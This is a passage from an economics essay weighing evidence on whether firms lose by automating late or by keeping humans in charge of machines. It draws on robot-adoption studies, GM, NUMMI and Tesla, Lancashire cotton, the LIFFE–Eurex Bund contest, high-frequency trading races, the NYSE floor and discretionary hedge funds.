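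As in the other results, adoption went with higher sales (by about a quarter) and more employees (by 11%), but most of this growth came too early for the robots to have caused it. In the years before their first robot arrived, adopters' sales and employment had already risen by about 9% relative to other firms in their industry. Five years later, neither differed significantly from its level just before the robot arrived.

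Bonfiglioli and her co-authors then looked for differences in automation that had nothing to do with a firm's orders. They multiplied existing robot use in each firm's industry by the share of the firm's 1994 workers whose jobs robots could do. A car-parts maker with many welders scores higher than one with few. The same difference in staff between two winemakers affects their scores much less, because wineries hardly use robots.

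The more exposed firms became more productive but lost jobs. By the researchers' rough calculation, robots reduced adopters' employment by 2.8% a year relative to non-adopters. The Spanish study, by contrast, had found an increase of about 10% within four years. The effect on sales was positive but not statistically significant.

This method has a weakness too, because exposed firms that never imported a robot lost jobs at the same rate as the full sample. Some may have bought robots from French suppliers, as the researchers suggest, or lost work to rivals that had robots. But firms with many manual workers may also have shrunk for reasons unrelated to robots.

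In Japan, cheaper robots seem to have created jobs. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes work by Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito that treated changes in robot prices as an outside influence on adoption. When prices fell, the industries that adopted robots used more of them and also employed more people, because they produced more.

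For the competitive-pressure claim, the disagreement about jobs matters less than the effect on adopters' sales and prices, because a firm can cut half its staff and still take its rivals' customers. The French evidence on sales and prices is divided. Bonfiglioli and her co-authors suggest that adopters may have kept part of their savings as higher profit margins, which would put less pressure on rivals. They also found that automation raised sales more in industries where customers could easily switch between products. But the online appendix to *Competing with Robots* estimates that exporters cut their prices by 1% to 6% after buying robots, though only the larger estimates are statistically significant.

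Non-adopters may also have had problems unrelated to their rivals' robots. *Measuring the Technological Bias of Robot Adoption* (Koch and Manuylov, 2022) found that productivity in Spanish manufacturing fell by about 6% in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, largely because of firms without robots. A rival that adopts robots can take a firm's customers, but that doesn't directly make the firm's own workers and machines less productive. Poor management or outdated products could explain both the falling productivity and the failure to adopt robots.

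Robots probably harmed some rivals of the firms that adopted them. The losses appear in three countries, and the Dutch estimate doesn't depend on Dutch firms' own reasons for buying robots. But no study has dealt with all the alternative explanations, and the larger estimates, such as the 15% to 18% loss of output in Spain, are among the easiest to explain in other ways.

### What did non-adopters lose?

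Most manufacturers in these studies had no robots, including many large ones:

| Group of firms | Share with robots |
|---|---|
| Spain, 2014, up to 200 employees | about 20% |
| Spain, 2014, more than 200 employees | about 60% |
| France, 2010–2015, up to 10 workers | 0.1% |
| France, 2010–2015, 10 to 250 workers | 1.9% |
| France, 2010–2015, 250 to 5,000 workers | 15% |
| France, 2010–2015, more than 5,000 workers | 57% |
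| Netherlands, 2009–2020, all manufacturers | 2.1% |

The French and Dutch figures are too low because the French study counts only firms that bought robots in those six years and the Dutch study counts only firms that imported them. The Spanish figure includes any firm that reported using robots. In the United States, about 2% of firms used robots, and these firms had about 15% of all employees, according to a 2019 census survey that Bonfiglioli and her co-authors cite.

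So a manufacturer could clearly stay in business without robots, at least for a time. This doesn't show that waiting was safe for a firm that could have used them. In 2014, 57% of Spanish vehicle makers had robots but only 3% of leather and footwear firms did, and a shoemaker without robots may have had no use for them. The benefits also depended on the size of a firm's market. In a later version of the Spanish study, Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020) found that robots raised productivity only at firms that also exported, so a firm that sold only in Spain may have given up little by waiting.

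Only the Spanish researchers estimated how many non-adopters closed. In their 2019 version, if robot users' share of an industry's sales rose from zero to half, two or three more of every 100 non-adopters would close in the next period. This result is not statistically significant once the researchers control for other changes in the industry. When they used the number of installed robots as the measure instead, the effect was more consistent but small. Doubling the number of robots raised a non-adopter's chance of closing by less than one percentage point.

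The main French study did not measure closures. It included only firms active from 2010 to 2015, so a company that lost its customers to a robot user and closed in 2013 is missing from the data. The study may therefore understate French firms' losses. The Dutch study reports changes in rivals' value added, hours and wages, but not how many rivals closed. Bonfiglioli and her co-authors did not study rivals, and they name this as a question for future research.

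None of the studies reports non-adopters' profits either, but the Dutch figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose a non-adopter has value added of €100, of which €60 goes to its workers and €40 is left for equipment, interest and profit. A one standard deviation increase in rivals' adoption reduces value added to €95.60 and the workers' share by 1.4 percentage points, to 58.6%. That leaves €39.60 for everything else, so the workers bear nearly all of the loss. In France the workers' share did not change, so the owners would have lost about as much as the workers in percentage terms. Neither loss would force most owners to change their approach.

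Firms without robots lost more in market share, but slowly. The French adopters gained a lead of 9% to 20% over five years, so they grew about 2% to 4% a year faster. If that gap lasted, firms without robots would take between 54 and 117 years to go from half of a market to a tenth. It might not last, since a robot may raise output only once. In that case, if one of two equal firms gains 25% and the other stays the same, they end up with 56% and 44% of the market and stay there until something else changes.

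Repeated purchases could add up to more than this. If the Spanish adopters and non-adopters had started with equal numbers of jobs in 1998, the non-adopters' share would have fallen from half to about a third by 2016. That is a serious decline, but it took 18 years and reflects every difference between the two groups, not only robot adoption.

The studies are also less informative about late adoption than about never adopting. A firm that bought its first robot in 2010, twenty years after some of its rivals, counts as an adopter in the Spanish data. The estimated gain of 20–25% is an average over firms that adopted at any time from 1991 to 2014, so it doesn't show whether late adopters gained as much as early ones or won back the customers they had lost. About 30% of the Spanish adopters later gave up their robots, which suggests that firms did not always need them to survive.

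### Robots and autonomy

A conventional industrial robot has a little autonomy. The Dutch study cites an international standard that defines such a robot as having "a degree of autonomy". A summary of the Spanish research, published on the economics website VoxEU, describes robots as working without direct or constant interaction with a person. Nobody approves each weld, but the robot repeats motions that engineers chose in advance. It has far fewer actions available than an AI agent that can choose a supplier, negotiate a price and pay the bill.

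The studies record only whether a firm used, bought or imported robots, so they can't show whether giving a robot more autonomy helped the firm. A factory where people inspect every weld looks the same in the data as one where nobody checks anything. Even a perfect estimate of non-adopters' losses would therefore measure only the effect of doing without robots, as in Hendrycks's comparison with hand looms. Firms that bought robots and kept people in charge of them count as adopters, so their results are part of the 20–25% gain.

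## When did automating early or heavily cost more than waiting?

Spanish manufacturers gained from robots on average, but some companies that automated may still have done better to wait. General Motors (GM) is the best-known possible example. In the early 1980s it was losing American customers to Japanese carmakers, and its new chief executive, Roger Smith, tried to win them back by replacing workers with machines.

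### Robots in car factories

GM spent more than $45 billion on acquisitions and automation between 1980 and 1985, according to *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014). That was more than Toyota and Honda together were worth at the time. Only part of the money went to robots, since GM also bought other companies and put up new buildings. Assembly Magazine names seven American towns that got a new GM plant in the 1980s.

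One of these plants, at Hamtramck in Detroit, opened in 1985 with 260 robots and 50 driverless carts, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *GM's Plants*, a web history based on press reports. Its companion page, *Results*, describes robots that smashed cars, sprayed paint everywhere and dismembered each other. Workers adjusted the robots too late because the monitoring computers produced more data than they had time to read.

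By 1985, GM's internal reports showed that the Japanese cost advantage had not changed after four years of heavy spending. The Tuck School of Business case study *GM and the Great Automation Solution* also reports that GM's market share fell from 48% to 36% under Smith. According to the same web history, Ford was close to bankruptcy in the early 1980s and automated more cautiously because it couldn't afford to compete with GM's programme. Ford's market value rose sevenfold between 1981 and 1987, while GM's share price rose by 35%. Ford also had a very successful new model, the Taurus, so its caution about robots explains at most part of the difference.

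In 1984 GM and Toyota opened a joint plant, New United Motor Manufacturing Inc. (NUMMI), in a factory at Fremont, California, that GM had closed two years earlier. Under GM, unexcused absence there had often exceeded 20%. Toyota ran the new plant, rehired the union's leaders and took 99% of its assembly workers from the old workforce. NUMMI became about as productive as Toyota's plants in Japan without being turned into a high-tech factory like Hamtramck.

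MIT researchers calculated that in 1986 Toyota's Takaoka plant needed 16 hours to assemble a car and had 45 defects per 100 cars. GM's plant at Framingham, Massachusetts, needed 31 hours and had 130 defects per 100 cars. NUMMI needed 19 hours and had as few defects as Takaoka, according to the project's book, *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990). Framingham was an old plant and not one of Smith's showpieces, so its figures show how far GM was behind, not the effect of robots. NUMMI is better evidence because it came close to Toyota's results with GM's former workers and ordinary equipment.

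MacDuffie and Pil, in *Performance Findings of the International Assembly Plant Study*, extended the comparison to plants around the world. They counted only tasks that nearly every plant performs, because otherwise a company that makes its own parts would look less efficient than one that buys them. To measure quality, they counted only faults that an assembly plant can cause, such as scratches and water leaks.

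| Plants | Hours per car, 1989 | Hours per car, 1993/94 | Defects per 100 cars, 1989 | Defects per 100 cars, 1993/94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | 16.8 | 16.2 | 63 | 55 |
| American-owned, in North America | 24.9 | 21.7 | 86 | 63 |
| In Europe | 36.9 | 25.3 | 91 | 61 |

The laggards caught up a good deal in about five years. Many European companies had started later than the Americans and improved the most, although their defect figures cover only cars sold in the United States, mainly luxury models.

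The Japanese companies won while automating slightly more than their American competitors. *From Fixed to Flexible* (MacDuffie and Pil, 1996) reports that in 1989 Japanese plants in Japan had automated 39% of their production steps and American-owned plants in North America 34%. The benefit depended on where the machines were and who worked with them. Automation clearly saved labour in welding and painting. In final assembly, where workers fit parts such as seats and dashboards, it saved little because the equipment needed so much maintenance. Some plants worked overtime because machines failed up to 30% of the time. Robots also helped more in plants that trained their workers heavily and organised them in teams, and the combined gain was larger than the sum of the gains from robots and new working methods separately.

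GM was therefore early with robots but late with the working methods that made them profitable. At Toyota, any worker who saw a problem could pull a cord to call for help and, if necessary, stop the line. This kept a human in the loop, but stopping the line for a popular model could cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit. The system works only if managers trust workers to stop the line for good reasons and workers trust managers not to punish them for it. According to Helper and Henderson, a GM vice president ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make a GM plant look the same. The manager knew at once that he couldn't copy the workers' motivation that way. GM took more than twenty years to adopt Toyota's methods across the company, too late to prevent its bankruptcy in 2009.

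Avoiding automation did not guarantee success either. At Volvo's Uddevalla plant in Sweden, small teams built whole cars largely by hand. They needed 40 hours per car, compared with 21 at NUMMI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint*.

Other carmakers had the same trouble with final assembly. Jürgens, in *Automation and Its Impact on Productivity and Workers*, describes how Volkswagen set out in the early 1980s to automate 25% of assembly in Hall 54 of its Wolfsburg plant. The machines often broke down and couldn't handle the growing number of models and options. The project missed its productivity and cost targets, and Volkswagen abandoned the concept in 1997. Toyota also tried automating assembly at its Tahara plant, while at a new plant in Kyushu it focused on better working conditions and work organisation. Toyota judged the Tahara automation a failure and dismantled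 it. Because it had tested the two approaches side by side, it could drop the worse one without rebuilding all its factories.

Tesla made the same mistake about thirty years later. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, planned a highly automated line that would make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017. In the last three months of that year, Tesla made about 2,400 in total. In April 2018 Musk told CBS that the company had removed a complex network of conveyor belts because it didn't work. That week he wrote on Twitter that excessive automation had been his mistake, and that "humans are underrated". Tesla reached 5,000 a week at the end of June, with the help of an extra assembly line in a tent, where workers did more by hand.

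A long chain of machines is fragile even if each machine is reliable. If a line has 50 machines that each work 99% of the time, and any failure stops the line, the line runs only about 60% of the time. A person can often work around a crooked part or a missing clip that would stop a robot. Musk later said Tesla had come within about a month of bankruptcy while increasing Model 3 production. But it recovered, and in 2020 became the world's most valuable carmaker.

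### Learning by trial and error

The owners of France's first mechanised cotton mills had much less experience to draw on than Tesla did. French households had spun cotton at home, and firms took up spinning only with the new machines, around 1800 (Juhász et al., 2020). The owners had to find out how best to arrange machines and workers in a building. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, by Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), uses records from French archives to compare the productivity of individual mills over the following decades.

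Productivity in French spinning mills was low at first and varied widely from mill to mill. It then grew quickly, mainly because the least productive mills closed, while new mills used better layouts that others had worked out by trial and error. Suppose four mills spin 2, 4, 8 and 10 kilograms of yarn per worker each day, an average of 6. If the two weakest close and two new ones open that spin 9 each, the average rises to 9, even though the two surviving mills have not improved. Other French industries that could introduce new technology without reorganising production did not show this pattern.

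Owners who entered the industry late could lose little by waiting, because they could build better mills from the start. Building early was a gamble, though some early mills were already productive. But households that never mechanised and kept spinning by hand lost most of their work to the mills.

After a firm adopts a new technology, its measured productivity may fall and later rise, a pattern called a productivity J-curve after the shape of the graph. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for this pattern among American manufacturers that adopted AI, using a Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants in 2021 and data on about 55,000 firms between 2012 and 2021. The AI did jobs such as checking products with cameras or predicting when a machine would need repair. About 23% of plants used any of it by 2021. Like the robot studies, the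 surveys measured adoption, not autonomy.

The researchers combined the answers into an index of AI use. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher were 1.33% less productive, after allowing for differences in size, industry, equipment, management and other technology. When the researchers instead compared each firm with its own earlier performance, the productivity loss between 2012 and 2017 was about 2%.

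A third method, which relied on plants with no shortage of AI expertise using more AI, gave a loss of 44%. This estimate applies only to plants that would not have adopted AI without this expertise, about 3% of the sample. They were much less likely than average to be highly digitalised, which probably made AI harder for them to use at first. The smaller figures are a better guide for most adopters.

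Older firms lost the most. The firm-level estimates imply that, with a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use, firms younger than about 13 years became more productive, while a 50-year-old firm became about 4% less productive. Older plants had dropped practices that used to work, such as reviewing production figures with ordinary workers. McElheran and colleagues calculate that this explains roughly half of these plants' loss. Many of the practices came from Toyota, so some plants seem to have used AI to replace the knowledge that GM had struggled to build up.

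Early adopters did recover, but slowly. Firms that scored one standard deviation higher on AI use in 2017 increased their employment by 0.8 percentage points more than other firms over the next four years, their sales by 0.5 and their sales per worker by 0.3. At that rate of growth in sales per worker, making up a 2% loss would take more than 20 years, though the comparison is rough because the two figures measure productivity differently. Younger firms gained more. The growth figures also leave out firms that closed before 2021, so they probably overstate the benefits of early adoption. McElheran and colleagues couldn't tell when the average adopter came out ahead, because they didn't know exactly when each firm had started.

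### Market pioneers

Research on new products also suggests that going first is risky. In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis used reports from the time to study the history of 50 product categories. Earlier studies had covered only surviving companies and had let them describe themselves as pioneers. Golder and Tellis found that 47% of pioneers had failed and that pioneers had an average market share of only 10%. On average, the companies that led these markets during their early growth had entered 13 years after the pioneer. Chux, for example, sold disposable nappies decades before Pampers did.

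Golder and Tellis's findings show that a company can enter late and still win. They don't show that a typical follower does better than a typical pioneer, because Golder and Tellis identified the early leaders by their success, and many other followers must have failed.

Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery explained in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988) when companies benefit from going first. A pioneer can keep its lead if it learns something rivals can't copy, takes scarce assets such as the best sites, or wins customers who would find it costly to switch. Followers do better if they can copy the pioneer cheaply, if they can learn from its experience, or if the technology changes and leaves the pioneer with outdated equipment.

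Owning a robot that anyone can buy does not by itself give a firm any of the advantages of being first. GM's purchases did not stop Toyota from buying robots later. An AI system might be different if it improved by learning from a firm's own customers, because a rival that bought the same software would not get those improvements.

### Ring spinning in Lancashire

The cotton industry of Lancashire, in northern England, is often cited as a late adopter that lost. In the late nineteenth century, spinners could choose between the mule, which skilled men operated, and the ring frame, which spun continuously and required less skill. By 1913 about 87% of American spindles were rings, but only about 19% of British ones were. Britain's exports of cotton cloth fell by about four-fifths between 1913 and 1938, and most of the industry eventually disappeared.

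Economists disagree about whether the mill owners made a mistake. Lars Sandberg argued in 1969 that they were right to keep their mules instead of buying ring frames. Lancashire had plenty of skilled mule spinners and made a lot of fine yarn. Ring frames saved less labour on fine yarn than on coarse, and they needed more expensive cotton than mules did, so the extra cost of the cotton could exceed the wages saved.

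William Lazonick replied in 1981 that this was true for each firm only because of how the industry was organised. Separate companies spun the yarn and wove it, often in different towns. Ring yarn came on heavy wooden bobbins, which cost more to transport and had to go back to the spinner. A company that did both in one place would have avoided that cost, so Lazonick thought the real failure was that nobody reorganised the industry. Timothy Leunig disputed this in 2001, finding that the separation of spinning and weaving did little to slow the adoption of rings.

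Even if Lazonick is right, rings alone would probably not have saved Lancashire. Mills in India and Japan paid much lower wages, and India, Lancashire's largest market, raised its tariffs after the First World War. New England's mills had switched mainly to rings long before, but many closed in the 1920s as production moved to the American South, where wages were lower. Many Lancashire mills had also taken on large debts in the boom of 1919–20 and could not easily pay for new machines when demand collapsed, which is a risk for any firm that plans to buy a technology later.

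### When waiting is cheap

A firm that waits gives up some of the gains from a new technology, but it may avoid part of the initial loss. Let D₁ be the total loss of an early adopter while it learns, D₂ the loss of a firm that adopts later, b the yearly gain once the technology works, and k the number of years by which the later firm's gains are delayed. Leaving aside interest and lost customers, waiting pays if

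D₁ − D₂ > b × k

Suppose an early adopter loses 5% of its usual yearly profit in each of three years and then gains 4% a year. A rival that starts three years later and copies a working design loses 5% for only one year before making the same gains. The rival avoids 10 points of losses but misses one year of gains, worth 4 points, so it ends up 6 points ahead. If the technology instead adds 12% a year, the rival ends up 2 points behind.

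The saving from waiting depends on whether the later firm can see what went wrong elsewhere. Tesla's problems were public, but many failures are not. Jürgens notes that carmakers usually keep their productivity figures secret. A firm that sees only its rivals' announcements might wait for years and then make the same mistakes.

Delaying the purchase of a machine also does less harm than delaying the development of the skills needed to use it. A company can order a robot quickly, but GM needed more than two decades to learn what NUMMI's workers and managers were doing, even though it owned half of the plant. A firm that delays a purchase can use the time to train its workers and reorganise its production. It can also adopt on a small scale and keep people in charge, as Toyota did when it tried out assembly automation at Tahara, so that it gains experience before a mistake can affect the whole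 company. The firm loses little by this caution if the technology's benefits don't depend on removing the people. If they do, the firm may learn from a cautious trial that the system works, but not how much a rival could gain by removing them.

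## Who lost when financial trading was automated?

In the late 1990s, the London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE), which relied on human traders, lost its biggest market to an electronic rival in less than two years. That market was Bund futures, which are contracts to buy or sell German government bonds at an agreed price on a later date. LIFFE had about 65% of the trading at the beginning of 1997 and less than 0.1% by October 1998. The rest had gone to Eurex, a Frankfurt exchange where customers traded on screens. Manufacturers without robots had lost business far more slowly.

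LIFFE used open outcry, in which traders stood in a pit, shouted prices and confirmed deals with hand signals. At Eurex a computer matched buyers with sellers, but people still decided what to buy and how much to pay. LIFFE's defeat is therefore evidence about adopting a technology late, but weak evidence about refusing to give it autonomy. Computers that choose trades became common later, and leaving those choices to people has cost some traders a great deal and others almost nothing.

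### How the Bund moved to Frankfurt

Pirrong's *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market* (2005) describes how Eurex spent several years preparing to win Bund trading. German banks founded the exchange in 1990 as Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB), and by 1993 it had 24% of Bund trading, mostly from German banks. In March 1996 it offered its screens to traders in London, and a year later the American futures regulator let it install terminals in the United States. By October 1997, American firms with these terminals supplied 18% of its Bund trading.

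A price war followed. Eurex stopped charging trading fees on the Bund in September 1997, and LIFFE did the same less than three weeks later. When both offers ended in January 1998, Eurex capped each customer's total fees at 4,500 marks, so large traders paid nothing for trades beyond the cap. LIFFE waited until late March to cut its own fee from 42 pence a contract to 25. Its market share fell by about one percentage point a month during 1997 and by an average of eight points a month between January and July 1998.

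The market moved this fast because it was prone to tipping. Pirrong quotes a former chairman of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange on what happens to an exchange whose rival keeps gaining: "At 45 percent you've already lost." Traders want to find someone on the other side quickly, without moving the price, and that is easiest where most people already trade. Suppose an exchange charges 50 cents a contract more than its rival, but its larger crowd saves each customer 60 cents, so everyone stays. If the crowd shrinks until it saves them only 40 cents, customers start to leave, which reduces the saving further, and soon nobody has a reason to remain.

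Small differences in cost can therefore decide which exchange gets the trading. Pirrong added each exchange's fees to its price impact, the amount by which an order moves the price against the person placing it. For an order of 100 contracts, LIFFE was about $4 a contract cheaper in October 1997. By January 1998, Eurex was 50 cents a contract cheaper for customers who reached its fee cap. Each contract covered bonds with a face value of 250,000 marks, or roughly $140,000. Pirrong concludes that a gap of about 3% of total trading costs was enough to move trading from one exchange to the other. In one of his calculations, which counts only fees and the spread between buying and selling prices, the gap is below 1%.

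Automation helped Eurex to charge less. Price Waterhouse estimated that the labour and equipment needed to carry out a trade cost about three times as much in a pit as on an electronic exchange. But Pirrong found that, with the same amount of trading, orders moved prices less in LIFFE's pit than on Eurex, perhaps because traders who can see each other are harder to exploit with inside knowledge. *Electronic versus open outcry markets* (Breedon and Holland, 1998) found that trading tended to shift towards the London floor when prices were volatile. Customers still abandoned the floor once the electronic market was a little cheaper overall.

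LIFFE's loss to Eurex is the best historical evidence for the competitive-pressure claim, since LIFFE was only slightly behind in performance and lost a whole market before it could respond. But the loss depended on unusual conditions, and Pirrong expects it to be the exception for a whole market to move from one exchange to another. German members, mainly the banks that owned the exchange, supplied about 81% of Eurex's trading in 1997, and Pirrong doubts that Eurex would have come close to LIFFE without them. LIFFE also cut its fees too late. When Eurex later tried to enter the American market for government bond futures, the Chicago Board of Trade had just cut its fees, and Eurex won only a trivial share in its first months. The Chicago exchange already had electronic trading by then, though, so it was not defending floor trading against an electronic rival.

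### How LIFFE survived

LIFFE went from a profit of £57 million in 1997 to a loss of £64 million in 1998, according to *Liffe story* (2024), a history by FIA, the futures industry's trade association. Its trade in Bund futures fell from 3.6 million contracts in September 1997 to 48,000 in September 1998, but the average value of its daily business had risen from £217 billion to £264 billion, The Independent reported. Much of its other business was in futures on short-term interest rates, which LIFFE still dominated.

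At first LIFFE's managers took this as proof that they needed the pits. In Verity (1998), *Liffe still losing ground to rival*, a spokesperson said that the Bund contract was simple enough for a screen but that no electronic system could handle the more complicated interest-rate products. Within about two years LIFFE had moved those products to screens too.

Garfield (1999), in *The bright side of Liffe*, blames LIFFE's delay on arrogance and vested interests. Its members had owned the exchange, and floor traders had pressed it to keep the pits. Milner and Solstad describe governments that similarly give in to established industries. After losing the Bund, LIFFE brought back a former chairman, Brian Williamson, who announced in November 1998 that it would have to cut 60% of its 1,000 staff. The exchange opened itself to outside investors and hurried to finish its electronic system, LIFFE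 Connect, which customers could use with software from many suppliers.

The launch of the euro in January 1999 gave LIFFE a chance to compete with other exchanges for new contracts on euro interest rates. By April it had nearly 90% of trading in the most important one, the Euribor future. The tendency of trading to concentrate on one exchange now helped LIFFE. It closed its last pits in November 2000 and sold its technology to other exchanges, including ones in Chicago and Tokyo.

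Euronext, which ran the Paris, Amsterdam and Brussels exchanges, offered about £555 million for LIFFE in October 2001. The price was 112% above LIFFE's market value just before news of the bids, according to Mondo Visione's *Offer For LIFFE* (2001). *Liffe's future lies with Euronext* reports that the London Stock Exchange and Deutsche Börse, the German company behind Eurex, had also made offers. Euronext completed the purchase early in 2002. It moved its own futures and options business onto LIFFE Connect and put LIFFE's managers in charge of it. Buerkle (2001), in *Euronext's new lease on Liffe*, gives this as one reason LIFFE preferred Euronext's bid.

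LIFFE automated late and lost badly to its rival, but its owners still ended up with a valuable company. It survived because it copied its rival while it still had other products to sell. An exchange that traded only the Bund would have had no business left to rebuild. The people in the pits did much worse than the owners. Garfield reports that the change hurt "locals" most, the freelance traders who had traded on the floor with their own money. Some retrained to trade on screens and others left the business. The Independent reported that traders in Paris deserted the floor of the Matif exchange within days of it introducing an electronic system.

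### Races between trading machines

Once exchanges were electronic, computers could send orders as well as match them. High-frequency trading firms use programs to buy and sell with their own money, often holding shares for only seconds or minutes. Many compete on latency, the delay between a signal and the response to it. They rent space for their computers next to the exchange's computers, and they send data between cities by microwave because microwaves travel faster through air than light does through glass fibre.

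A few millionths of a second can matter because prices in different markets are linked. Suppose a firm is offering shares in London at £10.01 when a price change elsewhere shows that they are now worth £10.03. Until the firm withdraws its offer, anyone who buys 1,000 shares from it makes £20. Fast traders send orders to buy while the firm sends a message to cancel, and whichever message the exchange processes first takes effect. Economists call trading on such outdated prices latency arbitrage.

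Researchers used to have trouble counting these races, because an exchange's usual records include the winner's trade but not the losers' failed attempts. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) counted them using all the messages that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about 350 large British companies over nine weeks in 2015. A trader whose message arrived too late to buy or to cancel had lost a race. There were an average of 537 races a day for each of the 100 largest companies, about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the fastest loser by only 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). About 22% of the trading in these companies' shares took place in races.

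A person needs roughly a fifth of a second to react to a signal, which is at least 20,000 times longer than that winning margin. The competitive-pressure claim is correct here, because autonomy improves performance so much that a firm can't compete if someone has to approve each trade.

Even among firms that used machines, a few won most of the London races. Three firms won about 55% of them and six won 82%. The same six accounted for 87% of race losses, so they mostly raced each other. The average race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner's trade was losing money a second later.

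The profits come from whoever was offering the outdated price. Firms that post prices know that faster traders will sometimes trade at old prices before the firms can update them, so they charge everyone slightly more to trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate this cost at 0.42 basis points (hundredths of one percent) of all trading, or 0.53 if they count only trading outside races. Someone who buys £10,000 of shares pays about 50 pence, and a pension fund that trades £1 billion a year pays about £50,000. The total across the world's stock markets is around $5 billion a year.

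A slow investor can easily survive a cost like this. A pension fund that plans to hold a company's shares for ten years doesn't need to win a race to buy them. It may even pay less to trade than it did when people ran the market, since Aquilina and colleagues note that electronic trading has, on the whole, clearly reduced trading costs.

Being slow matters more for a firm that competes on speed. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) studied 16 high-frequency firms that traded 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. The median firm took in about 7,000 kronor a day from these stocks ($900 at the late-2014 exchange rate), and a firm at the 90th percentile took in about 61,000 kronor. These are revenues before costs, but the accounts of five large firms suggested a similar difference in profits.

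Baron and colleagues measured how quickly a firm placed an aggressive order in a stock after someone accepted its standing offer in the same stock. They used almost the shortest of these delays as the firm's latency. The fastest firm's latency fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014. A firm's speed rank explained its revenue better than its latency in microseconds did, so a firm could become faster and still lose business if its rivals improved more. The fastest firms captured more of the profitable trades but didn't earn more on each krona they traded.

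Good firms might be both faster and better at trading, so Baron and colleagues also examined two occasions, in 2011 and 2012, when the Stockholm exchange offered traders a faster connection. Firms that moved up the speed ranking after these upgrades also improved their trading results, which makes it more likely that speed was the cause.

Even so, some slower firms survived. New entrants were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave the market. Those that left may have gone bankrupt or just stopped trading Swedish shares. But only about half of the 16 firms reacted at close to the fastest speeds, and the group's average latency stayed at around 25 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) for all five years. A firm can make money by predicting prices better instead of reacting to them sooner. Firms that chose to compete on speed faced severe competition, and each improvement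 by one firm put pressure on the others to spend more without making the firms better off as a group.

### The New York trading floor

Like LIFFE, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) lost a large part of its market to faster electronic rivals. Its share of trading in the companies listed on it fell from about 79% in January 2005 to about 25% in October 2009, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator. New rules contributed to the fall by letting traders pass over a better price if they couldn't reach it automatically. The exchange automated most of its trading during those years but kept a smaller floor where people still traded.

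By early 2020, machines carried out about 80% of trading on the New York Stock Exchange, and the number of floor brokers, who carry out orders for investment funds and wealthy clients, had fallen from about 2,000 a few decades earlier to a few hundred (Congressional Research Service, *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor*, 2020). The exchange also has designated market makers, who have a duty to keep trading orderly in particular stocks and do so partly by computer.

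The exchange then closed its floor on 23 March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and all trading was electronic until the floor partly reopened in late May. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) used the closure as an experiment, comparing changes in the exchange's stocks with changes in similar stocks on Nasdaq, which has no trading floor.

Without the brokers, the spread between buying and selling prices widened and pricing errors rose by 2% to 6%, according to University at Buffalo School of Management's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). Brogaard and colleagues compared two partial reopenings of the floor, whose differences helped them find the cause. They conclude that people who meet in person share useful information that algorithms lack. Clients can also give a broker some discretion over when to trade, which Roesch believes improves the results.

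In *Vestigial Tails?*, Edwin Hu and Dermot Murphy reached a less favourable conclusion about the closing auction, which sets the day's final price. Index funds and many other investors use that price to value their holdings. The NYSE accepts late orders for this auction through its floor brokers, while Nasdaq accepts none. Price changes in the auction were more likely to reverse afterwards on the NYSE, a sign that the closing price had been wrong. Large late orders explained the difference, especially in stocks where the brokers' fees were relatively high. The NYSE's forecasts of its closing prices became more accurate once the brokers had gone in the 2020 closure, according to early results summarised by the Congressional Research Service.

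The two groups of researchers disagree about the auction, since Brogaard and colleagues found that its quality fell when the floor closed. Both may be right about the rest of the day, because the brokers' judgement can be valuable in ordinary trading even if their special access to the auction does harm. That access also makes the floor weaker evidence that people can compete with machines. The NYSE reserves the last ten minutes before the auction for floor brokers, so some of their business comes from that rule rather than their skill.

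### Hedge funds that kept human judgement

Hedge funds, which invest money for wealthy clients and institutions, offer a more direct test of autonomy. In a systematic fund, a computer follows fixed rules and people seldom or never intervene in its daily decisions. In a discretionary fund, managers decide what to buy and sell, though many use computer analysis. These managers have adopted computers but given them less autonomy, as a cautious user of AI agents would.

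Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017) compared over 9,000 funds between 1996 and 2014, including some that had closed, in *Man vs. Machine*. They classed a fund as systematic if its description contained words such as "algorithm", "computer" or "statistical". This method can misclassify funds, and if it misclassified many, the groups would look more alike than they were.

They then removed the returns an investor could have earned from well-known strategies, such as holding the whole stock market. The remaining return is a better measure of what the managers or their programs added. Volatility, in the middle columns of the table, is how much returns go up and down.

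| Type of fund | Yearly return after adjustment | Volatility | Return divided by volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro, systematic | 4.9% | 10.9% | 0.45 |
| Macro, discretionary | 1.6% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Equity, systematic | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.34 |
| Equity, discretionary | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

Macro funds bet on things such as interest rates and currencies, and equity funds bet on shares. Systematic macro funds had three times the return of discretionary ones but took about twice the risk. After adjusting for risk, Harvey and colleagues consider the two approaches similar in both markets. The systematic funds are slightly ahead in the last column, but with less than 19 years of data, luck could easily produce differences of this size.

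All four researchers had worked for or advised Man Group, which sells systematic funds, and they wrote the article partly to answer investors who distrusted such funds. Any bias they had probably favoured systematic funds, so their failure to find a large advantage is fairly good evidence that fund managers didn't need to hand their decisions to machines to stay competitive. At the end of 2014, only 31% of the funds were systematic, and they managed 26% of the money.

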